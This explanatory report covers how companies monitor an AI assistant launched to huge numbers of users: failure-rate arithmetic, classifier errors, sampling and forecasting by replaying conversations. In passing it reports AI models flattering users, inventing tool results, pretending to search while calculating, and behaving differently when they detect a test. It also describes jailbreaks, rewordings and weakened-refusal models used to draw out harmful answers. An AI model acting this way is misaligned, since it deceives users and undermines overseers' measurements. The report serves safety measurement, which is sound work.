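# Monitoring an AI assistant for harm after a sudden launch to a hundred million users

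## What changes when an assistant reaches a hundred million people at once

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and draft text. Newer assistants can also act for the user, for instance by sending messages or buying things. Companies test an assistant before they release it and monitor it afterwards. In monitoring, staff measure what the assistant does in real conversations, look for replies that hurt someone, and fix the cause. When an assistant grows slowly, they can learn from the first hundred thousand users before the next million arrive. A phone maker, messaging company or mobile operator may not have that time, because it already has its customers when it launches the assistant.

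### Launches to people who are already customers

Apple (2026) counted more than 2.5 billion active devices in January. On 14 September, it released a new iPhone operating system with Siri AI (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). Siri AI is a rebuilt voice assistant that can search a user's messages, email and photos and carry out tasks across apps.

Apple limited who could use Siri AI at launch. iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) explained that owners of those phones still had to join a waitlist in launch week. Gizmodo reported that it would start in English only, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due in October. Siri AI was not available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blamed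 the Digital Markets Act, which Apple interprets as requiring it to open users' private data to rival assistants. Eligible owners had to install the update, turn on Apple's AI features, join the waitlist and wait for a notification, as eWeek's *Apple’s AI-Powered Siri Could Launch With a Waitlist in iOS 27* described before the launch.

A waitlist slows a launch, which a safety team would want, but the reporting ties this one to computing capacity. 9to5Mac thought Apple had used the list during beta testing, when many people waited one to two weeks, to work out how many servers it would need. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) said Apple could adjust the displayed waiting times as demand and capacity changed. On 6 November, less than eight weeks after launch, AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reported that Apple now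 used the list only during periods of high demand, and that AppleInsider had got instant access in a test that morning. *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* (Chawake, 2026) reported the same change.

Meta's Muse, a personal agent, grew by a different route, because people have to go and get it. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), published on 8 September, presented it as a program that proactively helps people meet their goals. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that just over 3 million people typed at least one prompt a week. Mark Zuckerberg said on Meta's October earnings call that about a quarter of those who had set up Muse used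 it daily, and that the company was building capacity for more than a billion people over the next few years, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

Telecom bundles fall between the two. In July 2025 the Indian operator Bharti Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search assistant. Its rival Reliance Jio followed in October with 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan, starting with its younger customers. Customers still have to claim these offers, but the plans are free and the offers come from their existing phone company.

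The way an assistant is distributed affects who uses it. People who download a chatbot have heard of it, want something from it and probably know that it makes things up, which may not be true of people who find one behind the button they used to set alarms. An assistant that comes with the phone is therefore likely to reach more children, old people, speakers of languages its developers tested little, and people who have never talked to a chatbot and will read its answers as they would an official notice. The mix of users can also change during the launch. Siri AI's first users had recent, expensive phones and used English. Later users who speak other languages will differ from them, so a low failure rate in the first week is weak evidence about the failure rate in the tenth.

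### One reply in a million

Take an assistant with 100 million users who each send five messages a day. It receives 500 million messages and produces 500 million replies daily. This imaginary assistant is the running example for all the later calculations. If one reply in a million is dangerous, then

500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 500 dangerous replies a day,

or about one every three minutes, day and night. A pre-release test of 10,000 prompts would turn up such a reply about once in a hundred runs of the whole test. (What larger samples can detect needs a calculation of its own.)

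The volume is realistic. Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, including timers and phone calls, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). That is five times the number in the example. The expected number of failures depends on how many messages people send, and headline user counts are a poor guide to that. If a quarter of Muse's 10 million account holders each sent five messages a day, they would send 12.5 million messages, and the one-in-a-million failure would occur 12 or 13 times daily. If the same model had a billion daily users sending five messages each, the failure would occur 5,000 times a day.

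An average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one group. Suppose that all 500 failures occur in one language, whose 200,000 speakers send a million messages a day in total. Their failure rate is one in 2,000 messages, even though the rate across the whole service is still one in a million.

### Why good test results do not settle the matter

An *offline evaluation* tests an assistant on a fixed set of prompts before release. *Production traffic* is the conversations people have with the assistant after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March as NIST AI 800-4, gives several reasons why an assistant can do well in offline evaluation and badly in production traffic. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt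 it handled safely in testing may get an unsafe answer later. Users write things that test authors didn't think of, in combinations that no test covers. The model also runs within a system of servers, tools and filters, any of which can malfunction. Researchers have also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so these models may behave differently in use. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in offline evaluations, but it flattered users so heavily after release that the company withdrew it within days.

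Rao and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what people do about this. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies each category to the running example.

| Category | Question | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of replies giving a wrong crisis-line number, before and after an update |
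| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes per day in which an overload stopped the safety filter |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Share of first-time users who take an invented answer for fact |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Successful attempts to get forbidden content, by language |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Serious incidents that reached the regulator on time |
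| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Change in heavy users' isolation over several months |

The list is useful mainly as a check on coverage, since a company can have excellent figures on operations and security and none on human factors. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. A gap there is a problem when a product launches to newcomers. One participant said that knowing whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes", and the same report lists knowledge of who the users are among the things monitoring teams lack.

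Its broadest finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. Participants were unsure what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They also said that a fast launch adds a difficulty, because human review has to grow as quickly as the user base and people may be unable to keep up. These findings rest on expert opinion, taken from workshop notes and papers that appeared before July 2025, and nobody tested a monitoring method as part of the exercise. They are better evidence that no agreed standard existed than that no method works. Still, a company that calls its monitoring "industry standard" is citing a standard that these practitioners could not find.

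### Reading 500 million messages

People can read only a small fraction of this traffic, so software screens it first. A *safety classifier* is a model that labels whether each message or reply belongs to a harmful category. Its *recall* is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. A classifier can score very high on one measure and very low on the other.

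Suppose that 10,000 of the day's 500 million messages come from people in danger, and that the classifier flags 8,000 of them, a recall of 80 per cent. Suppose it also flags one in every thousand harmless messages, a *false-positive rate* of 0.1 per cent. That adds about 500,000 false alarms to the 8,000 real cases, so precision is 1.6 per cent, or one real case in every 64 flags. Many systems therefore pass the flagged conversations to a *judge model*, a language model that reads a whole conversation and grades it against written criteria. A judge model costs more per conversation than a classifier and also makes mistakes.

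Reviewers can measure precision fairly easily by checking a sample of the flags to see how many are correct. Recall is much harder to measure, because the 2,000 messages the classifier missed are somewhere among the roughly 499 million it didn't flag.

### What makes each harm hard to see

With *self-harm*, the evidence is in the conversation, often in hints or in a request for "a story", but the victim is the user, who is unlikely to report a reply they asked for and may be dead before anyone else looks. Users complain about what annoys them instead. A week after Siri AI's release, MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026) described users cataloguing slow replies, odd behaviour on the Apple Watch and failures on tasks that the old Siri would have done. Feedback forms are selective too. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected most users to ignore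 pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer.

In a *scam*, by contrast, the user is the offender, is content with the reply and has every reason to keep quiet. The victim is outside the conversation and doesn't know which assistant wrote the text message from "the bank". The request may look identical to one from a bank employee drafting a genuine warning. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns in its chat traffic, cannot establish for certain what a user intends by a request, and it is hard to see how anyone reading a single conversation could. When an agent has access to money, a fraudster can also deceive the assistant and leave the user to pay. Shopping is already part of Meta's plan. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that the company intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps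 complete a sale.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The model's refusals may be weaker in a *low-resource language*, which has little digital text for training and testing, however many people speak it. The classifier and the judge model may be weaker there too, because all three learned from text in which that language is scarce. If all three fail together, the dashboard shows few flags for that language, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

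The last kind of harm builds up over many messages, none of them harmful on its own. An assistant may agree with a user a little too readily every day for three months, until the user is convinced of something they had only suspected, or has lost friends. A classifier that checks each reply separately will pass every one. Among the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, one asks how an incident report could capture a harm spread over thousands of people and perhaps invisible in each of them, and another concludes that delayed and diffuse effects may need long-term tracking. Tracking means keeping a record of the same person for months, which conflicts with the privacy promises companies use to sell these products.

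### Who holds the evidence

No single party can see all of this. The company that trained the model knows its test results and the weaknesses found so far. If another company distributes the model, the developer may learn little about how people use it unless the distributor monitors use and shares what it finds. The distributor also knows things the developer does not, such as the device, its language and region, when a wave of new users arrived, and sometimes whether the account belongs to a child. A mobile operator that gives away another company's assistant may know only who claimed the offer. The user has the whole conversation and is the only one who knows what happened afterward.

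Siri AI shows how little data a company may have to search for harm. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) described three tiers of processing, with simple requests handled on the phone, harder ones in Apple's own Private Cloud Compute, and the heaviest by a custom Gemini model in Google's cloud. Apple said that none of these queries is retained and that its contract bars Google from training on them. Accounts of Google's role differ. Engadget wrote that Gemini models were used to train the algorithms behind Siri AI, while Apple mentioned only on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute. A company that keeps no queries cannot search past ones for a harm it has just learned about. It could still run a classifier as the assistant replies and keep only a count of the flags, but it would have to know beforehand what to count. Meta may also lose the ability to read users'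 messages, since Сизов reported plans for a "Confidential VM" that would prevent even Meta from viewing what Muse users write.

Outside researchers start with the least information. They can send test prompts from their own accounts, ask users to donate chats, and search public databases of AI incidents, which depend heavily on press coverage. Company logs would be far more informative, but they contain personal data that a company often cannot legally share without consent. Participants in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues added that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

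## Calculating how rare a failure the monitoring can detect

The number of replies a company has to check to find a one-in-a-million failure depends on how it chooses the replies and how often the checker is wrong. When failures are this rare, even a small rate of checking errors can be much larger than the failure rate the company wants to measure.

### When the tests find nothing

Suppose a company tests n randomly chosen prompts and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest rate still worth worrying about is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

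(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%, at 95% confidence. In the running example, that rate would mean 150,000 failures a day. By the same rule, a company must check about 3 million random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. After launch, that is only 0.6% of one day's traffic, but the company still has to grade every reply in the sample.

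Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out the odd result that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The 150,000 is likewise an upper limit. The tests did not rule it out, but the true number could be zero.

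The rule also assumes that the tests are drawn at random from real traffic, which prompts written by a test team are not, and that the grader detects every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reported a recall of about 0.2 for one judge model that checked AI agents handling transactions. At that recall, 3/n becomes 15/n and the 3 million replies become 15 million. The limit on the failure rate is even looser for small groups of users. If a language accounts for a million of the 500 million daily messages, 10,000 tests spread in proportion to traffic include 20 in that language, and 20 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

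Seeing a failure once may not be enough to recognise it as a new kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set a stricter threshold for finding new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each type. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a type must have an expected count of about 20. With roughly 700,000 samples, the threshold is therefore a rate of 20/700,000, or 0.00286%.

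In the running example, a new kind of failure could therefore affect just under 14,300 replies a day without the audit being sure to find it. The rule of three would give about 2,100 for the same sample. The higher figure is more realistic, but it depends on the assumption about ten appearances, for which Williams and colleagues had only limited evidence, from one fairly common behaviour.

### Why most flags are false

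The share of messages in which something occurs is its *prevalence*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (the section on self-harm examines that figure). Apply it to the running example, with a classifier that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

| Messages | Per day | Flagged |
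|---|---|---|
| With signs of suicidal thoughts | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Without | 499,750,000 | 4,997,500 |
| All | 500,000,000 | 5,222,500 |

Precision is 225,000 / 5,222,500, or 4.3%. The classifier correctly passes 99% of harmless messages, but there are 2,000 times as many of them as real cases, so about 22 of every 23 flags are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 31%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives in order to get useful recall.

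In a *cascade*, a judge model rereads whatever the cheap classifier flags. If the judge also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on the messages it receives, it passes on 202,500 real cases and about 50,000 false ones, which raises precision to 80% but lowers overall recall to 81%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes, and the judge may well flag the same song lyric that the classifier wrongly flagged.

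### Working back to the true rate

A company may want to know how common the problem is, whether or not it can identify each case. It can't simply report the flagged rate, which here is 1.0445%, about 21 times the true prevalence. But if it knows the classifier's error rates, it can work backwards. Flags come from real cases that the classifier catches and harmless messages that it flags by mistake:

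flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the example, it gives (1.0445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.05%, which is the true rate.

Suppose the flagged rate is the same but the false-positive rate is really 0.9%. The formula then gives (1.0445% − 0.9%) / (90% − 0.9%) = 0.16%. An error of 0.1 percentage points has more than tripled the estimate, from 250,000 messages a day to about 811,000. If the false-positive rate is really 1.1%, the estimate is negative. An error in recall matters much less. If recall is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.05% to 0.056%.

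*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same weakness. Among 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. The false-positive rate came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

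An assistant company can do more validation than that, but it would need a lot. To know a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers must label about 38,000 harmless messages, and the prevalence estimate could still be anywhere from below zero to 0.16%. To narrow that range to between 0.04% and 0.06%, they would have to label about 4.8 million. Reading about 192,000 random messages without the classifier would give the same precision. For an event this rare, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate is close to useless for measuring prevalence, though it may still help find individual cases.

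The error rates must also be accurate for the people whose messages the company is now measuring. Edwards and colleagues make this a condition of using the formula, and a mass launch is likely to violate it. A false-positive rate measured on early adopters may be wrong for teenagers who arrive in week three and use exaggerations such as "homework is killing me."

Pinterest avoids much of the trouble by keeping false positives low from the start. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates each day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules, using a language model to label posts. The company tunes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured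 rate. The classifier in the running example is far beyond that point, because its false-positive rate is almost equal to its flagged rate.

The correction also fails when the labeller misses most cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable as recall approaches the false-positive rate, because the denominator approaches zero. For the judge model in *Catching One in Five*, a reported defect rate of 10% would imply a true rate of roughly 29% to 56%, which the paper offers only as an order of magnitude. The judge reported no defects on one of the paper's datasets, and no formula can recover the prevalence from that result.

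### Choosing which messages to read

Reading 192,000 random messages would turn up about 96 real cases, so reviewers would spend nearly all their effort on harmless messages. A company can use that effort better by reading more messages where it expects harm, provided it corrects its estimates for the uneven sampling.

In *stratified sampling*, analysts divide the traffic into groups, sample each group at its own rate, and weight the results by the groups' true sizes. In the earlier example, all 500 of the day's dangerous replies occur in one language, at a rate of one in 2,000. A sample of the whole service needs 3 million replies for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of that language alone needs 6,000. Analysts can use the smaller sample only if they think of that language beforehand, which is a good reason to give every language of the launch a minimum quota.

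*Importance sampling* gives each item its own chance of selection. A message with a 1 in 100 chance of entering the sample counts as 100 messages in the estimate, and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance counts as 100,000. At Pinterest, a post's chance depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. Dobi and colleagues found that adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level.

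A poor risk score makes such an estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because the weighting corrects for the score's effect on which items are sampled. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the score is riskier. When Dobi and colleagues raised it to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the original score. A few items with tiny chances of selection, and therefore enormous weights, dominated the result.

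### Why recall is the hardest number to get

In the running example, 10,000 random flags contain about 430 real cases, enough to put precision at 4.3%, give or take 0.4 points.

Recall depends on the 25,000 cases that the classifier missed, about one in every 20,000 unflagged messages. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged messages will most likely find none. If they find none, then by the rule of three up to 148,000 missed cases could remain, and recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. They would have to read about 2 million unflagged messages to find a hundred missed cases. A company that reports "90% recall" has probably measured it on a test set of known cases, which shows how well the classifier finds the kinds of messages people have already found or imagined.

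Two other methods take less work, but each can overlook harmful messages. Reviewers can concentrate on messages that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where misses are common, but they will rarely see a harmful message that the classifier confidently scored as harmless, perhaps because the slang was new. They can also run a second detector of a different design, confirm its hits by hand, and estimate the classifier's recall from the share of confirmed hits that it also flagged. If both detectors miss the same messages, as they may in a low-resource language, the estimate will be too high, so a company needs to measure recall separately for each language.

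### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A model's answers vary, so the same question can get a dangerous reply after many safe ones. Everything so far ignores this variation and assumes that a given message either causes a failure or doesn't. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often such replies occur. They put each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks, to five small open models 10,000 times. A separate judge model scored every answer. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

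| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest next word | 10,000 answers with normal randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from false positives by the judge, since even a very low false-positive rate will produce an occasional "harmful" verdict in 10,000 tries. False positives are unlikely to explain most of the jump from 1.6% to 74%, and the differences between models are further evidence against that explanation.

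Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the model's answers. They first made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse. To keep this version close to the original, they could blend the two models' word predictions or let the original take over after the first few words, and they used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

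probability that the original model gives this answer / probability that the unsafe version gives it

The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. Say that 250 of 500 answers are harmful and that the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer. The estimate is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, sampling directly from the original model would take about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

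The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked on ordinary questions, where the failure was flattery or an invented fact, but it was tested on only 20 prompts for each type of failure. The agreement is good evidence for probabilities down to about one in a thousand. The evidence is weaker below that, because 10,000 samples cannot measure a rate of one in a million, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the exact figures at that level are not reliable.

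Their most useful result for a launch is that rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of about 1 in 8 million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". The second figure is for the worst of 25 rewrites, and picking the worst of many noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, 11% of a subset of original requests drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% of their worst rewrites. For Phi-4 the figures were 5% and 31%. A hundred million people will use far more than 25 wordings, so a clean result on one phrasing of a dangerous question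 is weak evidence that other phrasings are safe.

Angell and colleagues also tried to predict the worst case among requests they had not yet measured. If a share F of requests has a harm probability below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9%, the chance is 63% for a thousand requests. Estimates from 30% of the rewrites predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But all the rewrites were versions of the same 309 requests, so this is little evidence of how well the method works on subjects missing from the test set.

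The method requires access to the model's internals, so a phone maker or mobile operator that distributes another company's model has to ask the developer to run it. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions and on models that answer without a reasoning stage. Follow-up papers have also used small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) used GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used two of the same models as Angell and colleagues. Estimating the daily number of harmful answers to a question also requires multiplying its harm probability by how often people ask it. A question with a one-in-10,000 risk that users send 200,000 times a day produces about 20 harmful answers a day.

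### Messages, conversations or people

The same events give very different percentages depending on whether a company counts messages, users or conversations. The 100 million users in the running example send 3.5 billion messages a week. If 0.05% of those messages show suicidal thoughts, the resulting 1.75 million messages could come from 1.75 million people who sent one each (1.75% of users) or from 50,000 people who wrote about nothing else all week (0.05%). The message rate is the same in both cases, but they call for very different numbers of counsellors. If each user has one conversation a day and an affected conversation contains two or three such messages, about 0.1% of conversations are affected.

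OpenAI reported signs of suicidal thoughts, including implicit ones, in 0.05% of messages, and explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of the users active in a given week. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid number of messages per person, because the message figure covers a broader set of signs.

False positives also become more likely when the unit is a user rather than a message. With a 1% false-positive rate per message, a user with no suicidal thoughts who sends 35 messages a week has a 1 − 0.99³⁵ = 30% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Among a hundred million users, that is about 30 million people a week. In practice the errors would cluster in people who write in a certain way, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but each of them more often. A company that plans to act on accounts needs to measure the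 false-positive rate per account.

Social media companies have argued for years about which units to use when measuring harmful posts. Facebook (2019) explained that it measures views of forbidden posts because posts do harm by being seen and a few posts get most of the views. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* objects that a small percentage of an enormous number of views makes the problem look negligible. The institute calculated 577,430 views of hateful material a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users, or nearly six per person. A company can avoid most of this dispute by publishing the count, the total it was divided by, and the number of people affected.

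## Forecasting failures, staging the rollout and rolling back

A company can decide how fast to launch based on how rare a failure its monitoring can detect. It first forecasts how often each known kind of failure will occur and writes down the conditions that would make it stop the launch. It then begins a *staged rollout*, releasing the assistant to a small share of users and widening the release only if the signals stay good. If one of the stop conditions occurs, the company can pause, switch off part of the product, or do a *rollback*, which returns users to the previous version.

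### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI makes its forecasts by *deployment simulation*. Staff take real conversations that people had with the current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced the method in June, and Williams and colleagues set it out in five steps:

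1. Staff draw user messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message, delete everything after it, and strip out information that could identify the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add anything important to their list and fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure. A judge model then grades the replies, and the share it marks as failures is the forecast.
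5. After release, the judge grades real replies under the same instructions. Staff check whether they missed a new kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how far off the forecast was.

Replayed conversations contain the usual mix of requests, including odd ones that no test author would invent. They are also hard for a model to recognise as a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, against nearly 100% of conventional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to do so during replay.

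OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 2,500 times a day in the running example. The method also tests only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates, but their graders labelled only the final reply, so the study provides little evidence about harm that builds up over months.

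Assistants that act for the user need simulated tools during testing, so that an unreleased model doesn't send real messages. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. It used about 120,000 tasks from its own employees and asked a judge to pick the real run out of each pair. At first the judge mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on this kind of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists deployment simulation among the company's methods. Coding is easier to simulate because the files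 can be restored, whereas a phone assistant that books taxis or replies to messages depends on other people, whose reactions are harder to imitate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies and scales the observed rate up to the 500 million daily replies in the running example.

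| Failure | Previous model | Forecast | Observed | Running example, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 18,500 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 160,500 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 195,000 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1,034,000 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 176,000 |

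The forecast for tool results accurately predicted that the rate would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's traffic. The forecast for "calculator hacking", in the last row, was 21 times too low. Most forecasts across the releases fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

A judge model produced all these rates, so false positives could account for much of the lower ones, such as the 3.7 for self-harm. Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the daily totals reliable.

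For a launch decision, whether a failure becomes more or less common may matter more than the exact size of the change. OpenAI usually judges this with a set of hard prompts drawn from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on the kinds of failure that both cover, counting only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

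Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures with either model and so predicted no direction of change. Without the extremism cases, the hard prompts are right in 7 of 10 cases, against 9 of 10 for the other method. Still, a test is a poor guide to a launch if it returns zero for both models while the real rate rises more than fivefold, as it did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

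An alternative that takes less work is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Overall, deployment simulation did no better than this. For GPT-5.4, it did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed count, was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. That is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants warning of a change, but nobody knows before a launch which rates will change substantially, so a simulated rise may be real or an error in the simulation.

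The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new ones on 20 April. They hadn't yet looked at the outcomes when they filed the new forecasts, but by then it was too late to inform the launch. The March forecasts showed no statistically clear advantage over either the hard prompts or the previous rates.

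To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulation didn't reproduce the real rates, as a perfect one would have, mainly because it ran the model through different software from the live product. The team estimates that with this corrected, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the software. A company that copies the method should begin with the same check, since it needs no new model and shows how large a forecast change has to be to be credible.

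### Forecasts for people who have never used the assistant

Deployment simulation replays the conversations of existing users, but a mass launch brings in new users. The sample behind OpenAI's results was narrower still, covering only the slower "Thinking" models and people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and "temporary chats", which someone might well use to write about something shameful.

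Williams and colleagues found that differences between old and new conversations caused less error than the flaws in the simulation, but they were comparing successive versions of ChatGPT a few months apart. They warn against reading the result as evidence that the method can withstand a big change in what a model can do. A big change in who uses it seems at least as risky. That is an inference, since they did not test the method on a launch to a new population. To see how large the effect could be, suppose that existing users meet a certain failure once in 100,000 replies. Newcomers meet it once in 5,000. If newcomers send 30% of the messages, the overall rate is

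0.7 × 1/100,000 + 0.3 × 1/5,000 = 6.7 in 100,000

The forecast would be 5,000 failures a day, but the real number would be 33,500. Staff could reweight the sample if they knew the mix of newcomers in advance and already had some conversations from similar users. They couldn't do this for a language in which nobody has yet used the assistant, because the sample would have no conversations in that language.

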